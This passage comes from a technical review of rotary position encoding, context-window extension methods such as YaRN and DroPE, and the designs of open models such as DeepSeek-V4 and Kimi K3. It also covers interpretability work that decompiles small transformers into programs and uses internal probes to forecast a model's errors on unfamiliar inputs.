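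For the half of the tasks most vulnerable to reversal, the researchers weakened the fast pairs in selected heads or stopped them from rotating. For the other half, they strengthened the fast pairs. Neither change required training. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen and 25 on Llama.

Those figures are for the best of several strengths the researchers tried on each task, judged by accuracy on the same examples. The rankings determined only the direction of the change. Even with this selection, accuracy improved in only 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. The gains show that a fixed set of rotation strengths isn't ideal for every task, but measuring the benefit on new questions would require choosing the strength on separate examples.

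### Stretching the context window

Training on long texts is expensive, so developers often train a model on shorter ones and then extend its context window. The usual methods slow the rotations so that long distances produce angles the model met in training. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, compare three of them. If the window grows by a factor of s, each method multiplies the speed of a pair by one of these factors:

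- Position interpolation: 1/s
- NTK-aware scaling: (1/s)^(2m/(d − 2))
- YaRN: (1 − κ)/s + κ

Here d is the number of dimensions in the head and m is the index of the pair, starting at 0 for the fastest. In YaRN, κ rises from 0 for slow pairs to 1 for fast ones.

Position interpolation slows every pair's rotation by the same factor, s, which is equivalent to dividing the position numbers by s. Suppose a model trained on 4,096 tokens must accept 8,192, so s = 2. A pair that rotates by 0.001 radians per token would reach an angle of 8.2 radians, twice its maximum in training. Halving its speed brings the maximum back to 4.1 radians.

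However, neighboring tokens become harder to tell apart. If the fastest pair peaks at the right token, with a cosine of 1, the next token normally gets a cosine of 0.54, but it gets 0.88 when the pair rotates at half speed. NTK-aware scaling and YaRN avoid most of this loss by leaving the fast pairs nearly unchanged and slowing mainly the slow ones.

That protects heads that attend by position but changes heads that match content. In the example, a key 3,000 tokens back is at an angle of 3.0 radians in training and 1.5 after scaling. If the two vectors start out aligned, the pair's contribution changes from −0.99 to 0.07 of its maximum, even though the distance was within the training range. Gelberg and colleagues found this difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where YaRN hardly affected the average attention of a positional head but shifted a content-matching head's attention to different tokens.

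They argue that this problem is unavoidable without further training. Some slow pairs don't complete a turn within the training length, so longer inputs produce angles that are new to the model. Any scaling method that prevents this must slow those pairs by at least the factor s, which alters the scores that heads use to match content.

*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* adds that the success of position interpolation depends on the text. It works when the relationships in long texts resemble stretched versions of those in the training texts. Copying a string partly meets this condition. Doubling the string's length doubles the distance back to the next token to copy, but the previous token is still one place away.

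*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* gives another explanation for why models break down on long inputs. According to the paper, queries and keys form separate tight clusters, which lets a head attend to a "sink" token when it has nothing useful to retrieve. Gemma's apostrophe head, for example, uses the start token this way. The paper argues that the extra rotation on long inputs damages this arrangement.

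After scaling, a model may accept a long input without using all of it. Gelberg and colleagues compared YaRN, without further training, with cutting the input down to the training length. On inputs up to twice that length, perplexity stayed steady with either method, but the model failed to retrieve information placed far from the question. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* describes the same pattern in models whose base is too small. Both results support the earlier objection to perplexity as a test of extrapolation.

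In practice, developers train models on long texts after scaling. Gelberg and colleagues agree that existing methods need this step to make real use of the added context, so the comparison with cutting applies only to models without this training.

### Dropping the encoding after pretraining

Gelberg and colleagues propose DroPE, a method that removes RoPE once pretraining is nearly complete and then trains the model briefly at the original context length so that it can adapt. In their view, RoPE helps a model learn but later limits the lengths it can handle.

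Their case for using RoPE first is that it speeds up learning. If every token in an input is the same, a NoPE model has to attend equally to all of them, and its queries and keys get no training signal. Real inputs contain different tokens, but their vectors are small and nearly alike at the start of training. The researchers proved that a NoPE model can then learn only slowly to attend to particular positions. At initialization, they measured a much stronger training signal toward attending to the current or previous token with RoPE, especially in deeper layers.

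To compare the methods fairly, they trained models with about half a billion weights on 16 billion tokens each. The DroPE model used RoPE for the first 14 billion tokens and no positional encoding for the last 2 billion. Its final perplexity matched the RoPE model's and was lower than that of a model trained with NoPE throughout.

They then tested retrieval by having the models find facts, called needles, in texts twice the training length. The table gives the percentage of successes over 500 trials.

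| Method | Several keys to look up | One key among many | Several facts for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| RoPE–NoPE hybrid with sliding windows | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

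DroPE did best on all three tasks, but it still failed more than half the time. NoPE came close on two of them, so much of the benefit seems to come from having no encoding at test time. Training with RoPE before removing it helped most when the model had to look up several keys.

DroPE also worked on existing models. SmolLM-360M, pretrained on 600 billion tokens, recovered over 95% of its original performance after less than 5 billion tokens of retraining without RoPE. After longer retraining, it retrieved 74.9% of needles, compared with 48.3% for the original model with YaRN. It averaged 30.5 across this test and four long-text tasks, compared with 19.9 with YaRN. Some of these texts were more than 80 times longer than the 2,048 tokens the model had trained on. Llama2-7B averaged 26.1 on three tasks with DroPE and 21.9 with the best scaling method.

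The comparisons with existing models favor DroPE, because the DroPE models received billions of tokens of extra training and the scaled RoPE models received none. The experiment with equal training avoids this problem, but its models were trained on far less text than the existing ones. Neither comparison includes RoPE models trained further on long texts, which is the usual practice. Removing RoPE also takes away the simplest way to build an attention head that looks exactly one place back. Most of the tests required finding information by name or meaning, so they don't show how well a model without RoPE would find an item by its exact distance.

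### What open models use

Recent open models range from RoPE on every head dimension to no positional encoding. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models that Wu and colleagues adjusted, uses RoPE in the standard way. DeepSeek-V4, a pair of models with one-million-token windows, applies RoPE to only the last 64 dimensions of each query and key (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The unrotated dimensions give the same content the same score at any distance, as in p-RoPE. Jerad and colleagues conjectured that such a mixture would combine local information with access to distant tokens.

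DeepSeek-V4 saves memory by using the same vector as both key and value. Rotating the key by its position j therefore also rotates the value, which would put absolute positions into the output. To prevent this, the model rotates the output back by the position i of the attending token. Each value's contribution is then rotated by a net j − i steps, which depends only on the distance between the tokens.

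Other models mix two kinds of layer. Local layers either attend to a fixed number of recent tokens, called a sliding window, or keep a running summary of the text. Global layers can attend to the whole input. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) describe a move away from RoPE in the global layers. Early Gemma models used RoPE there, a 2025 Qwen model used p-RoPE, and the newest designs use no positional encoding. Their objections to RoPE are that it adds computation and makes it difficult to extend a model to longer inputs.

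Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, has no RoPE in any layer, according to the machine-learning author Raschka in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Raschka says it inherited this design from the smaller Kimi Linear. The launch announcement by Kimi (2026) describes the model's layers and million-token window but not its positional encoding. Other recent designs usually keep RoPE in the local layers, and Raschka knows of no earlier model near the frontier that omitted it from every layer.

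K3 gets information about token order from its local layers, which use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Kimi's model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 global attention layers. Each KDA layer keeps a running summary that it updates one token at a time, so the result depends on the order of the tokens. SGLang, which makes software for running language models, confirms that K3 has no explicit positional encoding and gets position implicitly from this process.

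Dawes and colleagues explain how local layers can supply position to a global layer, using sliding windows as the main example. Suppose a local layer gives equal attention to the last w tokens. Its output at each position is then the average of w value vectors, and outputs at neighboring positions share most of those vectors. If the values are otherwise unrelated, the similarity of two outputs that are d places apart is about

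1 − d/w

and it is 0 once the windows no longer overlap. A global layer can use this similarity to give nearby tokens higher scores, much as ALiBi does.

A model made only of global NoPE layers has a weaker signal. At position i, each output averages all the tokens so far, so the similarity is about

√((i − d + 1)/(i + 1))

For tokens 10 places apart, the similarity is 0.995 at position 1,000 and 0.99995 at position 100,000, so the difference from 1 nearly disappears. With a window of 128 tokens, it is 0.92 at both positions. The hybrid therefore avoids the weakness of the 1/t signal that NoPE models can use to track position.

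Experiments support the explanation. In models with up to 350 million weights, the similarity between nearby outputs was present at initialization and grew stronger with training and depth. It also appeared in the scores of the global layers and in hybrids that used KDA instead of sliding windows. Smaller windows produced a stronger signal and lower loss, although the researchers call the evidence on loss preliminary.

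The signal has a limited range, however. After one local layer with a window of 128, the similarity is the same at 1,000 places as at 100,000. Later layers may extend the range, but this mechanism favors recent tokens and gives no direct way to attend to the token exactly 5,000 places back. The results on pointers suggest that such a model would do better at finding distant items by name than by distance.

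OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the positional encodings of their current GPT, Claude and Gemini models. It is therefore unknown whether the limits on RoPE apply to these models, or whether RoPE explains their errors on the pointer tasks.

### Accepting a million tokens

A model's advertised context window is the longest input it accepts, and memory largely determines that length. According to SGLang, a million-token input would take up about 105 gigabytes on one GPU if all 93 layers of Kimi K3 were global attention layers. Kimi K3 has 24 such layers, which need about a quarter of that memory. The KDA layers need only about 54 megabytes, because their summary of the input stays the same size however long the input is.

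Saving memory this way also limits how much of the input a model can use at each step. A summary of fixed size can't hold every detail of a million tokens, which is why recurrent networks failed to copy long strings. K3 therefore depends on its global layers for exact retrieval. In the updated K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, those 24 layers no longer attend to every position. Raschka explains that a learned component selects up to 2,048 positions for each query, which is about 0.2% of a million-token input. The model can select different positions at the next step, but it can't retrieve a token exactly if the component keeps leaving that token out.

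Some layers of DeepSeek-V4 merge small groups of tokens into single entries and attend to a selection of those entries, while others merge much larger groups and attend to all of the entries. A separate sliding window keeps recent tokens uncompressed. Merging or selection can lose a distant fact before RoPE affects the final attention scores, so a failure at long range isn't necessarily caused by the positional encoding.

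DeepSeek-AI reports that the strongest version of its model surpassed Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks with a million-token window. Such results show that the model can use distant information for the kinds of question in the benchmarks. They don't imply equal accuracy on every task at that length, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's errors in copying contracts, mentioned earlier, are a reason for caution. A test of whether a model uses its whole window would need to vary the location of the relevant text and the task: finding a fact by name, finding an item by position, comparing several passages, or copying one exactly.

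## Reading the learned algorithm out of a trained model

A test reveals a failure only if someone tries the right kind of input. Some researchers have instead looked inside the network, removing a layer to tell two sorting algorithms apart and swapping tokens to distinguish positional heads from symbolic ones. But these methods only work if the researcher already has a good idea of what to look for. A more general method would recover the algorithm from the weights, and researchers could then work out from the algorithm which inputs break it.

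*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewrites a trained transformer as a program in D-RASP, a language related to RASP-L and C-RASP, and then removes every line the program doesn't need.

### From weights to a program

The method applies to transformers with absolute encoding, where the vector entering the first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position vector. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it splits into four terms:

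score = (token, token) + (token, position) + (position, token) + (position, position)

Each term is a lookup table. The first has a row for every token that might attend and a column for every token it might attend to. These tables are much easier to read than raw weights. For example, if the largest entries in the position table are all one step off the diagonal, the head attends to the previous token.

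Later layers split in the same way, with a separate variable for every route through the network, so the program grows exponentially with depth. A model with one layer of four heads becomes a program of 56 lines, and a model with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Layer normalization mixes the separate terms because it divides each vector by that vector's own spread, so the method replaces the spread with a constant. The rewritten program is exact only if this substitution changes nothing, and in practice the change has to be small.

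The next step is pruning, which puts an adjustable gate on each connection and trains the gates to close as many connections as possible while preserving the model's predictions. A closed connection passes on a constant instead of information about the input. The method prunes connections in groups at first to avoid writing out millions of lines.

Finally, the method replaces the remaining tables and functions, where possible, with simple library operations such as "attend where the key equals the query". This worked for 34% of the attention tables, 30% of the output tables and 19% of the feed-forward functions in the published programs, and a person has to interpret the rest.

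Decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the model at every scored position, whether or not that prediction is correct. The comparison covers inputs of up to 150 tokens, although the models were trained on inputs of up to 50.

### A four-line program for brackets

One model learned strings of brackets nested at most four deep, with a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. At each position, it had to give every symbol that could come next. In plain words, the extracted program is:

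1. shares = the average of all tokens so far, with equal attention
2. allowed = a threshold function of the shares
3. scores = allowed, unchanged
4. prediction = every symbol with a positive score

Line 1 gives the fractions of a's, b's and start tokens. Line 2 allows another a if the fraction of a's minus the fraction of b's is less than four times the fraction of start tokens. It allows b if there are more a's than b's, and the end of the string if the two are equal. The start token occurs once, so its fraction is the unit for measuring depth.

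| String so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start token | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | a, end |
| aa | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | a, b |
| aaaa | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | b |
| aaaab | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | a, b |
| aaaabbbb | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | a, end |

One of the two weak points the program suggests is precision, because each bracket changes the shares less as the string grows. The model's accuracy was 100% up to length 100 and 98.3% at lengths 101 to 150, which fits this explanation.

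The program compares only totals, so it can't detect an earlier mistake. After the invalid string "ba", the totals are equal, so the program would allow the string to end. The comparison between program and model covered only valid strings, so whether the model makes the same mistake is untested.

Other extracted programs confirm mechanisms described earlier. The method recovered the matching rule and its two heads from the model that copies strings of unique tokens. In the sorting program, the current number attends mostly to slightly larger numbers, and a feed-forward function picks the number that receives the most attention. If no larger number exists, attention spreads out and the function ends the list.

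### What a failed decompilation means

For each task, the researchers selected the model that extrapolated best. The table shows the number of tasks on which that model was at least 90% accurate at lengths 101 to 150, and the number on which decompilation succeeded.

| Type of task | Tasks | Extrapolated | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

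Decompilation failed on all six tasks where even the best model did not extrapolate, including parity, addition and copying with repeated tokens. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues see this as a finding about transformers rather than a fault in the method, because they think a model that fails on longer inputs probably has no short program to find.

Some of their evidence supports this. They could prune most of the failing models only slightly even when they kept layer normalization, so replacing it was not the only obstacle.

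But the method can also fail on a model that extrapolates. It decompiled the models for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not the one for depth 3, which had a single layer with a single head and was perfect at every length tested. A short program for depth 3 exists, since changing the 4 to a 3 in the program above gives one. The model may compute the answer differently, but the failure to decompile it didn't mean it would do badly on longer inputs.

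Decompiling and extrapolating were also less closely linked across random seeds. Among 80 models, ten for each of the eight algorithmic tasks that could be decompiled, at least three could be decompiled but did not extrapolate, and at least three extrapolated but could not be decompiled.

Another experiment tested whether models that fail on longer inputs have a simple program for short ones. The researchers took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate at the training lengths but did poorly at lengths 101 to 150, and required the program to match the model only up to length 50. Three of the six decompiled under this requirement and three did not, so a model can be almost perfect on short inputs without yielding a simple program for them.

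In the three successes, the programs matched the models on short inputs but not on longer ones, where layer normalization began to matter. A program extracted from short inputs would have wrongly forecast the model's behavior on long ones. The main results avoid this problem by comparing program and model on long inputs too, but anyone who can run the model on those inputs can check its answers without a forecast.

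The evidence also comes from small models trained on one task at a time, with at most four layers of four heads each. RoPE would complicate the method, because the table that compares two tokens would change with the distance between them. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead extracts programs from a "Discrete Transformer" designed for the purpose. That should make extraction easier, but it doesn't help with inspecting an existing ordinary model.

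### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

Predicting how a model will behave on unseen data may not require working out its whole algorithm. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge bracket strings, using data that fit two rules: the brackets are properly nested, or there are just equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules give different answers only for strings such as "))((", and the training data contained none.

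The researchers looked for heads whose attention, on ordinary strings, distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. They predicted that models with such a head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with the head followed the rule, and 68% of those that followed the rule had the head. For a similar sign in 79 models trained on the question-forming task described earlier, the corresponding figures were 76% and 85%.

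The 96% is less impressive than it looks because few two-layer models clearly preferred the counting rule. But Li and colleagues found that attention patterns improved the forecast even after accounting for depth and other training settings.

The heads whose presence predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule did not always help it do so. When the researchers forced all heads to attend equally, models with one type of predictive head followed the rule less often, as expected. Models with the other, more common type followed it more often, which means those heads had been interfering with the rule.

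This experiment also suggests that pruning a model down to the parts that matter on ordinary inputs could remove parts that matter on other inputs. Forcing equal attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the unfamiliar ones.

A model can switch rules when the input changes. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 classified the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it often fails there and they were at least 99% accurate.

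### Forecasting individual errors

A deployed language model has no population of similar models for comparison. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead predicted which of a model's answers were wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, on five tasks: finding the name that is not repeated in a sentence, judging whether a price is within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction to hide knowledge of Harry Potter.

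Their approach starts with a simple hypothesis about how the model solves a task. For example, if a prompt says that Ann and Bob were working and Ann decided to give a book to someone, the model might first work out that the unrepeated name comes second and then retrieve "Bob". The researchers search for the part of the internal vector that stores this position. If they have found it, copying that part into the model's run on another prompt should change the answer in a predictable way.

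Counterfactual simulation uses such transfers to check a new answer. The method copies the stored place from the new prompt into k prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the new prompt's stored place is "second", the model should now give the second name in each of them:

score = (number of prompts with the predicted answer) / k

A high score means the model computed the place clearly and used it as expected, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

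Value probing takes less compute because it needs no transfers at prediction time. A linear classifier reads the same part of the vector and estimates the probability of each possible value. The method treats the answer "second" as more reliable if its probability is 0.98 than if it is 0.55. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

The researchers compared both with the model's confidence (the probability it gave its own output) and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the vector at the prompt's last token. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Each arrow in the table goes from ordinary prompts to altered ones, and the confidence figures are the best of four versions.

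| Task and alteration | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name, with Chinese names | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.80 → 0.61 |
| Price range, with another currency | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.78 |
| Country, with examples from Suriname | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
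| Multiple choice, with a misleading option | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.80 → 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, with a reworded request | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.77 → 0.65 |

The simpler methods often matched or beat counterfactual simulation on ordinary prompts, but simulation was best in 8 of 10 settings with altered prompts. Value probing was much less reliable. One likely reason is that a model can clearly store a wrong value, such as the wrong country for a city.

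Confidence became less useful as the model made more mistakes. In the country task, the prompt gave two example cities from one country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate and the best confidence score had an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence AUC fell to 0.74, while simulation's AUC stayed at 0.93.

The advantage comes partly from using the part of the vector that stores the place. With Chinese names, a probe for correct answers reached an AUC of 0.81 when trained on that part, but only 0.54 on parts with no such role. This is compatible with the bracket experiment, where heads that worked against a rule still predicted it, because that study compared many models to find out which rule each had learned. Here the aim is to tell whether a single model is applying a known procedure to a particular input.

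Counterfactual simulation requires someone to propose the procedure, and its search assumes that a linear part of the vector stores the key value. It also makes its prediction only after the input arrives, so it can flag a possible failure but can't list in advance the kinds of input that will fail.

The AUC also doesn't show how many of a detector's flags would be false alarms. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but errors may be rare in practice. If 4% of answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones, only about one flag in seven marks an error.

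### When looking inside adds little

Internal signals can seem more informative than they are if they are compared only with the model's final answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model with 0.6 billion weights that always answered yes when asked whether a conclusion was valid. A probe of its internal activations distinguished valid from sabotaged conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, which suggests the model had knowledge that its answers didn't show.

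But much of that information was also in the output. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated the two kinds of conclusion 75% as well as the best probe did, but the scores were all shifted toward "yes". Four worked examples in the prompt corrected the shift and raised the model's accuracy to 82%. In a model with 4 billion weights, the probe had no advantage over the output scores.

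This objection does not explain the results of counterfactual simulation. AUC depends only on how a method ranks the answers, so shifting all the confidence scores by the same amount would not change it. The objection does show that output scores are a fairer baseline than the answer alone.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains linear probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict success before the model writes anything.

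A harder test is to predict whether a model that has solved a problem will still succeed on altered versions of it, such as the same triangle problem with different side lengths. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition in which entrants make these predictions for olympiad mathematics problems.

In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used the model's uncertainty during its written reasoning was right 69% of the time. The margins of error were about 8 and 10 points, so the difference between the two methods is uncertain. The organizers scheduled the final results for December 1, 2026.

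### What a forecast for a deployed system would need

Decompilation gets much harder as models grow. The formula that gives 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers of four heads gives about 6 × 10^32 for one with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Pruning in groups avoids writing these lines out, but it yields a readable program only if a small part of the network is enough for the task.

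A deployed model also handles many tasks at once. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, but they suggest it might contain short programs for individual tasks. Induction heads are an example. Forecasting the model's behavior would then require predicting which of these programs it will use on a given input. This could be as difficult as finding the programs, judging by the mixture of position and content in ordinary retrieval and by the bracket models that switched rules.

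When a model reasons in writing, each step becomes part of the input to the next, so mismatches between the program and the model would compound. A 90% match on single steps would therefore not be enough. One wrong step can also lead the model to an input unlike any the researchers examined.

If a model can run code, a forecast of how it handles long addition has to cover different steps. The model doesn't need to add the numbers itself, but it must call the tool when needed, pass on the numbers correctly and interpret the result. Passing on a 300-digit number is a copying task, so the model's weaknesses at copying still matter. The result also depends on external software, whose behavior can't be read from the model's weights.

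Even an incomplete account of the algorithm can help researchers choose what to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretations should predict what a model will do under new conditions, and that researchers should use them to design tests for failures that existing evaluations miss. The bracket program, for example, gives a reason to test strings that begin with a closing bracket. To show that such a prediction is useful, researchers would have to record it before running the test and compare it with predictions that are easier to make, such as those from the model's own confidence or from ordinary tests on longer inputs.
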